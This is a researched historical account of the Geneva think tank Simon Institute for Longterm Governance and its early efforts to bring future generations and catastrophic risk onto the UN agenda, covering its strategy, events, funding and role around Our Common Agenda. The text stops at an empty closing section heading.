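# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's early work on future generations and catastrophic risk at the UN, 2021–2022

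## What the Simon Institute was founded to do

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in March 2021 to get the United Nations and other international bodies to give more consideration to future generations and to disasters that could do lasting damage to humanity. It began with catastrophic risk in general and has since narrowed its work to artificial intelligence.

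A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm worldwide. Researchers use different thresholds for severity, a common one being the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity. Cremer and Kemp (2021) note in *Democratising Risk* that most definitions would include the Black Death. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or irreversible worldwide collapse, so a pandemic that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Some philosophers, following Nick Bostrom, also count any permanent loss of humanity's potential for a desirable future, which makes the term depend on what one finds desirable.

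Future generations are people not yet born, not today's children and youth. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, gave a stronger version, in which the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. Longtermism developed largely within effective altruism (EA), a movement aimed at doing the most good with evidence and reasoning. Both of the Simon Institute's founders came from that movement.

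Stauffer and Seifert met as students of international relations in 2014 and set up EA Geneva a year later. Stauffer later studied complexity science, did forecasting research at Geneva's Graduate Institute and advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on evidence in policymaking. When the institute launched, he worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which helps academics inform policy debates. Seifert left university in 2016 to expand EA Geneva's projects. According to the European Leadership Network's profile *Konrad Seifert*, he was also a co-founder of EA Switzerland, which he built up into a professional body that ran on roughly 500,000 Swiss francs a year.

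Stauffer and Seifert (2021) presented the institute to fellow effective altruists on 29 March, in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*. They described three years of preparation by a working group at EA Geneva and more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers. They reported that most of the policymakers saw a need for support. However, it is easy for a diplomat to agree in an interview that help would be welcome.

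The governing board's six members had more expertise in decision-making and risk than in diplomacy. Ralph Hertwig directed the Centre for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute, and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos led research in the decision analytics and risk department at the University of Southampton. Igor Linkov was a senior science manager at the US Army Corps of Engineers. Catherine Rhodes ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Martina Kunz was a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Nicolas Seidler directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer worked. A separate group of advisers provided diplomatic expertise.

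The institute's name also reflects its purpose. Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American political scientist, economist, psychologist and computer scientist who won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in Economics. He is best known for bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions under cognitive constraints, which are most apparent in complex situations. On this view, a diplomat who neglects the risk of a rare disaster may lack the time and tools to think about small probabilities, rather than being callous or badly informed.

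### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities are meant to lead to its goals. The institute's theory began from the premise that civilisation can flourish in the long run only if humanity anticipates and reduces global catastrophic risks and builds systems that can withstand shocks. The founders chose to focus on policymaking because they considered it the most influential way people deliberately coordinate around values. They wanted to improve it in at least four ways.

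1. Public narratives should include future generations and treat human progress as something that happens over long periods.
2. Institutions should take the interests of future generations into account. The founders pointed readers to a talk by Tyler John, whose proposals with William MacAskill, as Harris describes them in *Paper summary: Longtermist institutional reform*, include research institutes inside government, a futures assembly, "posterity impact statements" and, more radically, an upper house.
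3. Policy agendas should cover tail risks (unlikely outcomes with extreme consequences) and the ways these interact. The UN agenda that follows the Sustainable Development Goals after 2030, for example, should include catastrophic risks other than climate change.
4. Decision-making should rest more on ethics, evidence and sound reasoning, cope better with complexity, uncertainty and urgency, and deal more productively with groupthink and conflicting preferences.

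The institute started with the fourth, better decision-making. The founders saw policymaking as a long argument in which consensus emerges gradually, and they thought an outsider who helped people conduct it would learn what they needed and earn their trust. Seifert added a tactical reason in the discussion under the announcement. Advice on how to decide could draw on existing knowledge, avoided conflicts of interest and committed the institute to no particular policy, so it could change course later. The trust and contacts it gained would then help it bring about the other three improvements, by letting it spot, or even create, the rare moments when a new agenda item or an institutional reform becomes possible.

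Learning to reason better about uncertainty doesn't in itself make a delegate care about the year 2200. It helps her serve her government, which may care mostly about the next five years. The founders therefore set out to teach the skill and the concern together. EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* page, written for donors, describes training that practises group decision-making while fostering an understanding of extreme risks and why reducing them matters. Combining the two makes the plan more coherent, but it also makes the training less neutral than the phrase "decision-making support" suggests.

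On the other hand, starting with general competence avoids a common objection to longtermist reform. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Objectives of longtermist policy making* doubted that making institutions more longtermist has a much larger effect than other institutional reforms. The commenter argued that we know what good short-run outcomes look like, and that an institution that produces them will keep doing so for as long as it lasts. If so, better decision-making would be worth having even without the other three improvements.

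The founders divided the work into three lines. Policy support meant training policy networks, which they defined as everyone who helps make policy, from officials and academics to lobbyists. Field-building meant building a community in Geneva of international civil servants and researchers concerned with the long term. Research meant synthesising what scholars know about policymaking, modelling how policy systems change and testing tools in real policy settings. The first projects were a table-top exercise on pandemic preparedness for people working around the Biological Weapons Convention, a network of civil servants and risk researchers, and a series of working papers in place of a planned book.

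Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge already supplied information about catastrophic risks. The institute wanted to help policymakers absorb it. It also promised benefits to effective altruists, including career advice and introductions to policymakers. The founders called these benefits one of their main motivations.

### Why the UN, why Geneva, why "longterm"

Reducing catastrophic risk is a global public good. Everybody benefits, including people not yet born, so each country is tempted to leave it to others. Some risks, such as nuclear war, arise between countries, and others, such as pandemics, require coordinated oversight. Seifert and Stauffer added that no longtermist policy organisations were working at the multilateral level, since existing ones worked on the United States and Britain and only marginally on the European Union. National security concerns seemed to constrain work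 at the national level, whereas multilateral bodies offered neutral ground and an indirect way to reach nearly every government.

All this shows that countries need to coordinate, but not that they will do so through the UN. A sceptical commenter made this point a year later under the institute's *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One* (2022), noting that the New START treaty on nuclear arms did not come out of a UN framework, that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget, and that the United States is reluctant to work through UN structures. The commenter wondered whether restraint by the US, China and perhaps Britain might be enough for some risks. The institute made a modest claim in the update, calling the UN "a source of symbolism with some agenda-setting and policy design power" and leaving the full justification for a later post. The multilateral case looks good for biological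 weapons, where a treaty exists and its member states meet in Geneva. It is a good deal weaker for technologies controlled by two or three powerful states, where it rests on the hope that international norms will eventually reach them.

The founders had several reasons to choose Geneva. It hosts much of the UN system and diplomatic missions from almost every country, and they said its policy events draw more people each year than the city's 300,000 inhabitants. They also counted $17 billion in local foundations, which is almost impossible to raise money from elsewhere, although the institute named no Geneva foundation among its funders when it reviewed its first year. They already lived there, which probably mattered as much as any other reason, because a new organisation with two staff has little besides its contacts. They explained why they had not chosen Brussels but did not discuss New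 York, the seat of the General Assembly and the Secretary-General, whose office would soon give the institute its largest opportunity.

The founders took a deliberate risk by putting "longterm" in the name. They wanted to help establish long-term governance as a field, find allies quickly and guard against drifting from their values as the organisation grew. They judged that concern for future generations was already respectable in policy circles, and that a focus on the far future was rare but "not off-puttingly exotic".

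Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on a prominent longtermist argument, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices. They rest the case for prevention on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, offer more support for the founders' choice, suggesting that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. But if Shulman and Thornley are right, the founders named the institute after a premise that its audience did not need to accept. The name could also suggest that the institute worked only on distant harms. Düvel, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses "long-term governance" for collective action on problems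 such as radioactive waste, climate change and biodiversity loss, whose foreseeable harms lie in the distant future, whereas an engineered pandemic could come next year.

### Insiders and campaigners

The founders were much more cautious about publicity than about the name. They planned no policy recommendations or advocacy campaigns "in the foreseeable future". Instead, they would work with small groups through personal contacts and embed their training in the projects of established bodies such as the UN Institute for Training and Research. They would avoid EA branding because it might cause reputational damage or politicise the work. They wrote that public attention can shift political agendas but easily backfires on an organisation too small to handle the response.

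Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft of the announcement, questioned this reasoning at length. The founders seemed to offer a choice between public campaigning and building up capacity, he wrote, and had left out the option in between, which is to take specific recommendations quietly to a few key policymakers. Other longtermist organisations appeared to be doing exactly that, and it might work especially well for cheap, technical policies that most people ignore. He also asked what would follow if the problems were urgent. An important opportunity might close, or a catastrophe might arrive, while the institute was still making friends. (Aird did not hold this view himself, and he warned anybody who did to think hard about the downsides before acting.)

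Seifert largely accepted the middle option. He replied that targeted advocacy was a way to build capacity, because it reveals allies and allows small tests. For the time being, the institute would keep to the general message that the long-term future matters more than policy reflects and that the world neglects catastrophic threats. It therefore intended to advocate, but without making specific demands in public. That restraint turned out to be temporary, since Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* profile now lists policy recommendations among the institute's activities.

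Seifert conceded less on urgency. He argued that longtermists had few policies ready for adoption, so there was little to rush, and that a newcomer that sounded alarmist would lose what credibility it had. He expected most of the institute's impact to come in 5 to 20 years, and acknowledged that if an existential catastrophe were very close, the institute could do little beyond helping key people to coordinate. Aird suggested treating the institute as one part of a portfolio in which other groups covered the nearest dangers, and Seifert agreed. This is sensible, but it makes the strategy depend on those other groups being ready for near-term dangers.

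They differed most over who opens windows of opportunity, the moments when policy can change. Aird thought that outsiders sometimes do, and cited climate activism and the civil rights movement. Seifert replied that "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He argued that policymakers under pressure reach for whatever looks best at the time, so pressure helps only once a good proposal is ready. He cited research, mostly from the United States, in which the success of advocacy campaigns correlated with advocates' network connections and knowledge of institutions but not with campaign budgets. Aird called this a small update in favour of insider strategies, which seems about right. The correlation may partly reflect well-connected advocates choosing campaigns they were likely to win, and comparing budgets with contacts does not show whether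 mass movements work better than quiet persuasion.

Seifert also argued that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. Aird answered that members of the European Parliament do, and that UN delegates take instructions from governments that face elections. Seifert did not reply. Aird had the better argument on this point, because UN officials can draft and suggest, but the member states decide.

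Later in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge published a criticism of existential risk research that is also relevant to the insider approach, though they did not aim it at the Simon Institute. They argued that the field's dominant framework rests on moral views that few people hold, and that a small group with wealthy backers was gaining influence over decisions that affect everybody. They wanted policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and win the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks.

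The institute's precautions addressed part of this criticism. Because it made no recommendations, it could not push a fringe one through, and its board brought in the wider study of risk that Cremer and Kemp found missing from the field. But the precautions guarded mainly against embarrassment and backfire. The founders looked to the longtermist community for feedback and to longtermist funders for money, and some of their supporters inside the UN, the EU and the US could not be named in public because of their jobs. None of this gave anyone outside those circles a say. The institute ran into this problem in practice, reporting in 2022 that many policymakers found proposed solutions to existential risk too reliant on "techno-utopian worldviews".

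### The 24-month test

The founders gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to scale up and show first signs of impact. Within 18 months at most, they expected surveys and case studies to show that:

- policymakers used insights and tools from the training in their work;
- policymakers better understood global catastrophic risks and longtermism;
- longtermists better understood international policymaking;
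- individuals improved their career plans;
- the institute's research could pass academic peer review.

Aaron Gertler, another commenter, admired the commitment but found some of the measures fuzzy and asked what would happen if the institute failed. Seifert agreed that some were fuzzy and wrote that pilot projects would establish baselines by the end of September 2021, leaving a year to collect data. None of the five signs included a number, and only peer review involved judgment by people with no connection to the institute. None required a change in policy, which is fair for a two-year-old organisation, but this meant the institute could pass without having affected any decision at the UN.

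The board would make the decision and had full power to close the institute. Hertwig described its job as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases", and Seifert admitted that they did not yet know themselves. The board had some ties to the founders, since Seidler ran both Stauffer's workplace and a partner organisation in the training. The institute could also run out of money before the board decided. Both founders had funding only until the end of 2021, and the smallest sum they asked for, $113,000, would have kept the institute going until the end of 2022, about ten weeks before its own deadline.

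## The first year in Geneva: meetings, a pandemic exercise and research papers

Seifert was the only person who worked full-time for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in its first year. Stauffer gave it at most 60 per cent of a working week on top of his university job, and COVID-19 pushed most UN meetings online. In its year-one update, the institute still counted 18 events with 504 attendees, 14 texts and a database of 270 key contacts. Almost all of the ten talks it listed were to universities, existential risk researchers or effective altruists. Fewer events involved the UN, but they are better evidence of whether the strategy worked.

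| Event | Who ran it | The UN's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day online workshop on global catastrophic risk | The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the institute | Officials of international organisations attended |
| Talk at the Biological Weapons Convention's Meeting of Experts, summer 2021 | The institute, with a Cambridge speaker | The treaty's secretariat welcomed it |
| Session at the UN High-Level Political Forum, July 2021 | The institute | The forum hosted it online |
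| Dinner during the Convention's Meeting of States Parties, November 2021 | The institute alone | Senior diplomats and officials attended as guests |
| Event on complexity and information overload | The institute and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface | The UN Research Institute for Social Development co-organised it |
| Tabletop exercise on pandemics | The institute, with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface | The UN Library invited the institute to run it |

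The institute wrote that this work had earned it "mandates from UN institutions", but there is no sign that any UN body in the table commissioned or paid for anything. The phrase better fits the Secretary-General's office, which asked the institute to contribute to Our Common Agenda.

### Workshops, talks and a dinner

Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Cambridge centre, whose head sat on the institute's board, asked the institute for help with the workshop. Her centre wanted a lasting channel between researchers on global catastrophic risk and the officials who might use their work. About 30 people took part, half of them researchers and half risk managers and policy staff from international organisations. Rios Rojas told the institute that its facilitation and its framing of the subject had been instrumental. Some participants talked afterwards about moving their careers towards neglected catastrophic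 risks. The UN disaster office and the International Science Council said that they wanted to understand such risks better. This was only an expression of interest, but the disaster office later worked with the institute.

Lalitha Sundaram, also from Cambridge, gave the talk at the Meeting of Experts, on global catastrophic biological risks. The treaty's secretariat liked the idea of making the subject more visible, but the audience was small because COVID rules limited attendance and the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, was unavailable. The talk was the only public event the institute managed to hold in person all year.

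The dinner in November went much better. The biosecurity group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was coming to Geneva for the Meeting of States Parties and asked the Simon Institute for help. The founders gave the group practical information and arranged lunches and dinners, including one for senior members of national delegations and international organisations. The Simon Institute said it had successfully introduced the guests to the idea of existential risk. It valued what the researchers learned at least as much, because diplomats at a private dinner will share opinions and inside information that they keep out of a formal session.

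The founders had interviewed 28 experts and planned a two-hour workshop on behavioural science and existential risk for the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's annual review of the Sustainable Development Goals. Because of the pandemic, they replaced the workshop with an online session that included a talk on the behavioural science of evidence-based decision-making. The title no longer mentioned existential risk.

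### The pandemic exercise and the Swiss project

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk their way through a simulated crisis. The institute's exercise lasted three hours and dealt with the governance of an outbreak caused by an engineered pathogen. The UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains diplomats and military officers, invited the institute to run it.

Getting diplomats to take part was harder. The exercise took three hours, which is a long time for a diplomat to set aside, and the institute reported that many would also have needed security clearance. Its list of outputs for the year includes developing the exercise but no sessions with diplomats. The founders concluded that they should take the exercise to places diplomats already had permission to attend, such as national missions and training programmes, and they planned three sessions with the Geneva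 Science-Policy Interface. The work brought them contacts and a good deal of knowledge about biological risks, but neither is evidence that the exercise changes how anyone handles an outbreak.

The Swiss government gave the institute its clearest commission. The Directorate of International Law in the Department of Foreign Affairs agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on the governance of existential risk, led by the board member Igor Linkov. The planned work included a paper on the role of international law, policy briefs and contributions to government reports. Switzerland had proposed the collaboration through the institute's board members. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface, whose director was also on the board, agreed to pay a further CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise. The board's connections helped the institute secure both grants, which is normal for a new organisation but makes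 them weaker evidence of outside demand.

### Institutional fit

The institute's main working paper, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, was an attempt to identify how present institutions fall short with respect to the far future. Its central concept, long-term institutional fit, adapts an idea from the study of environmental agreements.

The political scientist Oran Young (2002) observed in *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems* that rules for managing nature work only if they match what they manage. An agreement on salmon fails if it leaves out a country with jurisdiction over part of the migration route. A rule that entitles each farmer to a fixed quantity of river water fails in a dry year, when the entitlements add up to more water than the river carries. Young proposed giving each user a percentage of the annual flow instead, so that the claims shrink with the supply. For systems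 that can change abruptly, such as the climate, he recommended monitoring and rules that governments can adjust quickly. The ozone treaty, for example, lets its members speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers without each state ratifying the change.

*Policymaking for the Long-term Future* lists four dimensions on which institutions need to improve: spatial, temporal, functional and representational. The first three are standard in research on environmental institutions, and pandemics illustrate each of them.

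Spatial fit means an institution covers the same area as the problem it addresses. A new virus can cross an ocean in a day, but authority over hospitals, laboratories and borders stays with national governments. The World Health Organization can advise those governments, but it cannot send inspectors into a country that refuses them entry.

Temporal fit means that an institution can act at the speed its problem develops. Infections may double every few days. The International Health Regulations give governments 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization after assessing an event as a possible international emergency, which is fast enough in principle, but a government can delay the assessment. The Biological Weapons Convention holds its main review conference only about every five years, although the relevant biotechnology changes much faster. A mismatch can also arise over longer periods,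 because decades may pass between severe pandemics, and by then the people who remember the last one have retired and their budgets have been moved to other work.

Functional fit concerns the connections within a problem. A pandemic can start in an animal, a laboratory or a weapons programme, and early on its origin may be unknown. Separate bodies deal with human disease, animal disease and biological weapons, and dangerous experiments may not be the main responsibility of any organisation.

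The fourth dimension, representational fit, most naturally means that the people who bear the consequences of a decision have some say in it. Longtermism is relevant here because if a pandemic permanently damaged civilisation, most of its victims would be people not yet born, and no delegation in Geneva represents them.

The framework is a useful checklist, mostly because it keeps "think more long-term" from being a criticism of politicians' characters. But improving one dimension can weaken another. The Biological Weapons Convention has more than 180 members, which gives it excellent spatial fit, but it works by consensus, which makes it slow. Young also warned that rules that are too easy to change encourage special interests to rewrite them, so a gain in temporal fit can weaken representation.

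A more serious limit of the analogy with ecosystems is that a poor fit may go unnoticed. When a fishing agreement fits badly, the catch falls and people notice, but an institution for preventing engineered pandemics could be badly designed for 40 years and look fine until it fails. Young found that even visible mismatches often persist because institutions are "sticky" and some people profit from the existing rules, so fixing a poor fit is harder than finding one.

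The journal *Futures* rejected the paper. The institute said the reviewers' comments were valuable, and it planned to rework the framework into an academic article. It also said that practitioners and academics were very interested in the working paper, and that it was discussing the practical implications with the Swiss government.

### A model of policy change and a review of the evidence

The institute had one paper accepted, by the journal *Complexity*, after major revisions. The paper reviewed how researchers have used complexity theory to study policymaking, then built a baseline model of policy change as a coevolving network. People in such a network influence those they are connected to, as in an ordinary network model, but their connections also change instead of staying fixed. In a simple, well-known version, a simulated person compares opinions with a contact. If they disagree,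 the person either replaces that contact with someone who agrees, with probability p, or adopts the contact's opinion, with probability 1 − p. Most of the network ends up sharing one opinion when p is low, but it splits into disconnected groups when p is high.

If policymaking works anything like this, the institute's introductions between people who would otherwise never meet could matter a great deal. But a baseline simulation can show only that such a mechanism is possible, and the institute said the research was not meant to be directly useful to policymakers.

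The third paper was a rapid review, a quicker and less exhaustive form of systematic review, of the evidence on four strategies for strengthening decisions in policymaking. *Government Information Quarterly* rejected it, though one journal's rejection is only weak evidence against a paper. The review dealt with the premise behind the institute's whole plan, that outsiders can help policymakers make better decisions. The paper accepted by *Complexity* gave the institute the peer-reviewed research it had promised but did not test that premise.

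The founders did not intend research to be the main activity. They decided to build a research team only if they received more than twice the money they were asking for and found a highly qualified person to lead it.

### Finding the right words

The institute had trouble describing its work to both of its audiences. Existential risk researchers found some of its framings insufficiently technical, while policymakers found others too theoretical. Optimistic officials disliked the subject because they wanted to talk about progress. Others asked why they should worry about unlikely disasters when so much that was already happening seemed dangerous. Many policymakers also understood probability distributions even less well than the founders had expected, which made it harder to present a case that depended on a small chance of an enormous loss.

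One practical lesson the founders drew was to adapt their message to the institution, because some UN bodies think in terms of security and others in terms of development, sustainability or human rights. They saw that this could leave them saying different things to different people, so they proposed to be open about their choices of wording and to run at least two studies testing how audiences react to existential risk concepts.

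The other lesson was to begin with disasters that everybody knew. The institute could use COVID-19 and the nuclear dangers of the war in Ukraine to explain how things could be worse. This probably works as an opening, but the institute was concerned with something much worse than COVID, and an official who has just lived through the pandemic may conclude that the task is to prepare for another one like it.

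The institute's own supporters were also confused about its work. It published nothing on the EA Forum between its launch and the year-one update. The commenter who had doubted the UN's importance, whom the institute later addressed as Nuño, wrote that he still had only a vague idea of how the staff spent most of their time. He suggested they simply say they were trying to build relationships with very busy bureaucrats who had some altruistic inclinations. The criticism was fair, because the institute's role was to translate between experts and officials.

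### Money, and the value of a dinner

The founders sent six proposals, for about $600,000 in total, to EA Funds, which distributes effective altruists' donations, and received $46,000. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, found the institute promising but too new to recommend. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. The year's income was roughly CHF 144,000 ($156,000), less than the sum of the grants and gifts the institute listed, presumably because some of the promised Swiss money had not arrived.

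As the institute understood it, the funders worried mainly that a newcomer with ambitious public plans and little record of careful policy work might confuse important concepts or put off potential allies, making it harder for later groups to get a hearing. They also thought an organisation would be harder to vet than two individuals, and harder to shut down. The EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, therefore paid for a minimal version of the institute until it could judge the results after March 2022. The institute agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 in the meantime.

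The founders replied in their update that longtermists with experience of international policy saw little danger in their work, and that the most worried people knew the least about the UN. They added that a lack of funding was itself a risk, because two people could not manage a crisis. Both points have some merit. But a diplomat who finds a pitch off-putting usually stops answering emails, so friendly feedback from those who stayed in touch is weak evidence that nobody was put off.

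To show what it had achieved, the institute estimated what would have happened without it, but called these estimates educated guesses at best. Its most concrete figure concerned the November dinner, for which a biosecurity grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000. The institute put the dinner's cost at $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time.

The estimate shows that one grantmaker in the field thought the dinner was worth far more than it cost, but little else. The grantmaker, who is unnamed, came from the community the dinner served and was putting a hypothetical price on what was probably the institute's most successful event. That price reflects what the contacts and information were worth to the researchers' side, and nobody has linked the dinner to a change in the Biological Weapons Convention. Even at face value, $50,000 is about a third of the institute's income for the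 year.

Nuño's main question was how much of the value to credit to the institute. He could not tell, because it worked mostly through collaborations. He asked whether the Cambridge workshops would have taken place anyway, and how much less likely the Oxford researchers would have been to meet diplomats without the institute's help. He distinguished counterfactual value, the difference one party's absence would make, from Shapley value, which averages a party's added contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined.

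Suppose the dinner was worth $50,000 and needed both the institute and the Oxford group. Each can then claim a counterfactual value of $50,000, so together they claim twice what the dinner was worth. Under the Shapley value, each gets $25,000, or about $16,700 if the diplomats count as a third indispensable party. Even $16,700 is more than double the cost, so the dinner looks like money well spent under either method, provided the $50,000 is roughly right. The institute's share shrinks further if the Oxford group could have arranged a decent dinner by itself.

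The institute thanked Nuño for "very reasonable critiques" and said it had meant to respond in depth, but that this was never the best use of its time. The question went unanswered. By then the institute had secured about two years of funding, so its funders were evidently willing to support it without an answer. Nuño had thought a grant sensible as a gamble on a large payoff. He later wrote that his comment had set an inhuman standard for people running an organisation, though he did not think it was exactly wrong.

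Most of the new money came from two sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed $381,000 in general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It had turned down an earlier application without comment. Its selection process favours projects that excite at least one assessor over projects that all of them like, so the grant does not show that the assessors agreed on the institute's merits. In July 2022, the EA Forum's entry on the institute recorded a larger grant of $820,000 from the Future Fund. Together the two grants were worth almost eight times the first year's income. They covered the $650,000 that the founders needed to work full-time for two years, but not the $4.3 million they wanted for a team working on Our Common Agenda until 2025.

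The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. Grantees now faced the possibility of having to return money they had already received. Under US law, a bankrupt company's creditors may be able to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). If the institute had received its $820,000 by July, the payment was outside that period, but another type of claim can cover payments made up to two years before the filing. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients to return their money by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who did not.

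More than 50 non-profits had returned about $70 million without litigation by the time of the findings quoted in the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. A later post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, reported that the deadline for suing the rest had passed, although one participant in the discussion raised a possible exception for large grants to recipients outside the United States. The institute, a Swiss recipient of $820,000, fits that description, but the participant suspected that the danger was more hypothetical than real. Neither the institute nor FTX seems to have said publicly whether any of the grant was returned. The institute survived, and Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a later grant of $1,461,194 over two years.

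## Future generations and foresight in the UN's Our Common Agenda

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published Our Common Agenda on 10 September 2021, six months after the institute's launch. Member states had asked him for recommendations a year earlier, on the UN's 75th anniversary, and his answer set the themes for a second term lasting until the end of 2026. He treated the pandemic as a reason to prepare for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". Six of his proposals came close to what the institute wanted:

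- A Declaration on Future Generations, in which states would spell out their duties to people not yet born.
- A Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would speak for the people expected to be born over the coming century.
- A Futures Lab, which would assess the long-term effects of major policies and report regularly on large trends and catastrophic risks.
- A new role for the Trusteeship Council, the UN organ that supervised territories on their way to independence. It has been idle since the last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994, and Guterres suggested turning it into a forum that acts for future generations.
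- An Emergency Platform, a procedure for bringing governments, UN bodies and others together in a severe global crisis of any kind. It would not meet in normal times.
- A Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. Strategic foresight is the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions.

Guterres also planned a High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by former heads of state or government, to develop the ideas. Governments would then consider them at a Summit of the Future, planned for 2023 and later postponed to 2024.

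In its year-one update, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance counted 17 of the 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda* as directly relevant to longtermist goals. By July 2022, its *SI OCA Plan* (2022) put the number at 15, and the institute considered seven of those particularly relevant and tractable. It listed only those seven, so outsiders cannot check the counts of 17 and 15.

### How existential risk got into the text

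The institute credited this to Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, and to staff of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and claimed no credit itself. They had personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office and helped introduce the terms "existential risk" and "intergenerational global public goods". Ord advised on the report as an outside expert. He stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for risks worse than COVID-19. Both points are in the published text. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), a paper commissioned for Our Common Agenda, also lists Ord in its acknowledgements, along with Adam Day of the UN University, who later became the institute's contact there.

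This is good evidence for Seifert's belief that quiet, well-connected advice works. It also illustrates what worried Cremer and Kemp, who noted that the field's ideas had reached the Secretary-General's reports. A handful of researchers had put a concept into a document addressed to every government, and the request for it had not come from public deliberation. But the report contained only proposals, and governments could later drop the concept.

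The term "existential risk" soon became less precise. Our Common Agenda describes the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale as an existential risk to humanity. According to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), Guterres named "three existential threats" in September 2026: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Inequality is very harmful, but it is hard to see how it would wipe out humanity. The institute had warned in its 2022 plan that the language of existential risk might become diluted.

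### The institute's plan

The institute had planned to approach the organisations carrying out Our Common Agenda and was "pleasantly surprised" when they got in touch first. It intended to brief the Advisory Board on existential risk reduction as an intergenerational global public good, and to advise on how to account for people living after 2100. It also planned to help the UN University develop the board's report, contribute research to the first global risk report and build an alliance of supportive states.

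By July 2022 the institute had a more specific plan. Stauffer would work with the UN University's Centre for Policy Research as a research fellow. The institute would write papers on "future-proofing" the board's report and Our Common Agenda, and another on the safe governance of advanced AI. It gave the board and the global risk report high priority, the Declaration low to medium priority and the Envoy low priority. This was a reasonable way to divide a tiny staff's time, since the board would influence the summit's agenda and the institute already had a formal link to the people drafting the board's report.

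The plan had much less detail on diplomacy. Its column for building support among governments read "TBD" for all five proposals. It listed the alliance of states as something to assess, with a general intention to focus on the Global South, but named no countries for it. Yet the institute knew how much depended on governments. It observed that no country had clearly stepped up as a champion, and that Russia had complained that selected elites might set the summit's agenda. A 2013 report on future generations by Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, had received little attention from member states.

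An alliance centred on the Global South would have been difficult in any case. GCSP's *The Future of Multilateralism* reports that many Global South representatives prioritised investment in the Sustainable Development Goals and changes to the international financial institutions. The Simon Institute, a small Swiss think tank focused on the long-term future, had little to offer on either.

### The public-good argument

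The planned briefing relied on an argument from economics. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A lower risk of human extinction fits this definition very well. But people tend to pay too little for public goods, and in this case they do so for two reasons.

To illustrate the global part of the argument with invented figures, suppose a programme to prevent engineered pandemics costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to people alive today, spread equally over 20 countries. No country will pay $10 billion to gain $5 billion, so the programme doesn't happen, even though it would leave the world $90 billion better off. If the 20 countries split the bill, each pays $0.5 billion and gains $5 billion. Each would do better still by letting the other 19 pay, so they need an agreement with some way of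 holding members to it.

Now suppose the programme is worth only $8 billion in total to everyone alive today, but another $8 billion to each of the next ten generations. The total benefit is $88 billion, far more than the $10 billion cost. But even if all 20 countries cooperate perfectly, they will reject the programme if they count only the benefits to their living citizens. Future generations would receive most of the benefit but cannot vote, bargain or contribute. Better cooperation among existing governments does not solve this intergenerational part of the problem. Someone has to include future people's interests in the calculation, which is the case for an envoy or a declaration.

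How much those interests count depends partly on discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. At 3 per cent a year, with 25 years to a generation, the later generations' $80 billion shrinks to about $7 billion. The programme still passes, but almost nine-tenths of that $7 billion goes to the first three of those generations. An official who discounts this way can accept the argument and still give very little weight to anyone born after 2100. Many longtermists reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later, and this disagreement matters more than any question about the UN.

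The argument had appeared earlier in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which discussed political representation for future generations and a UN office for existential risk reduction. More recently, in a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the speaker used the same two reasons to explain why markets and governments underinvest in reducing extinction risk.

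### What the institute delivered

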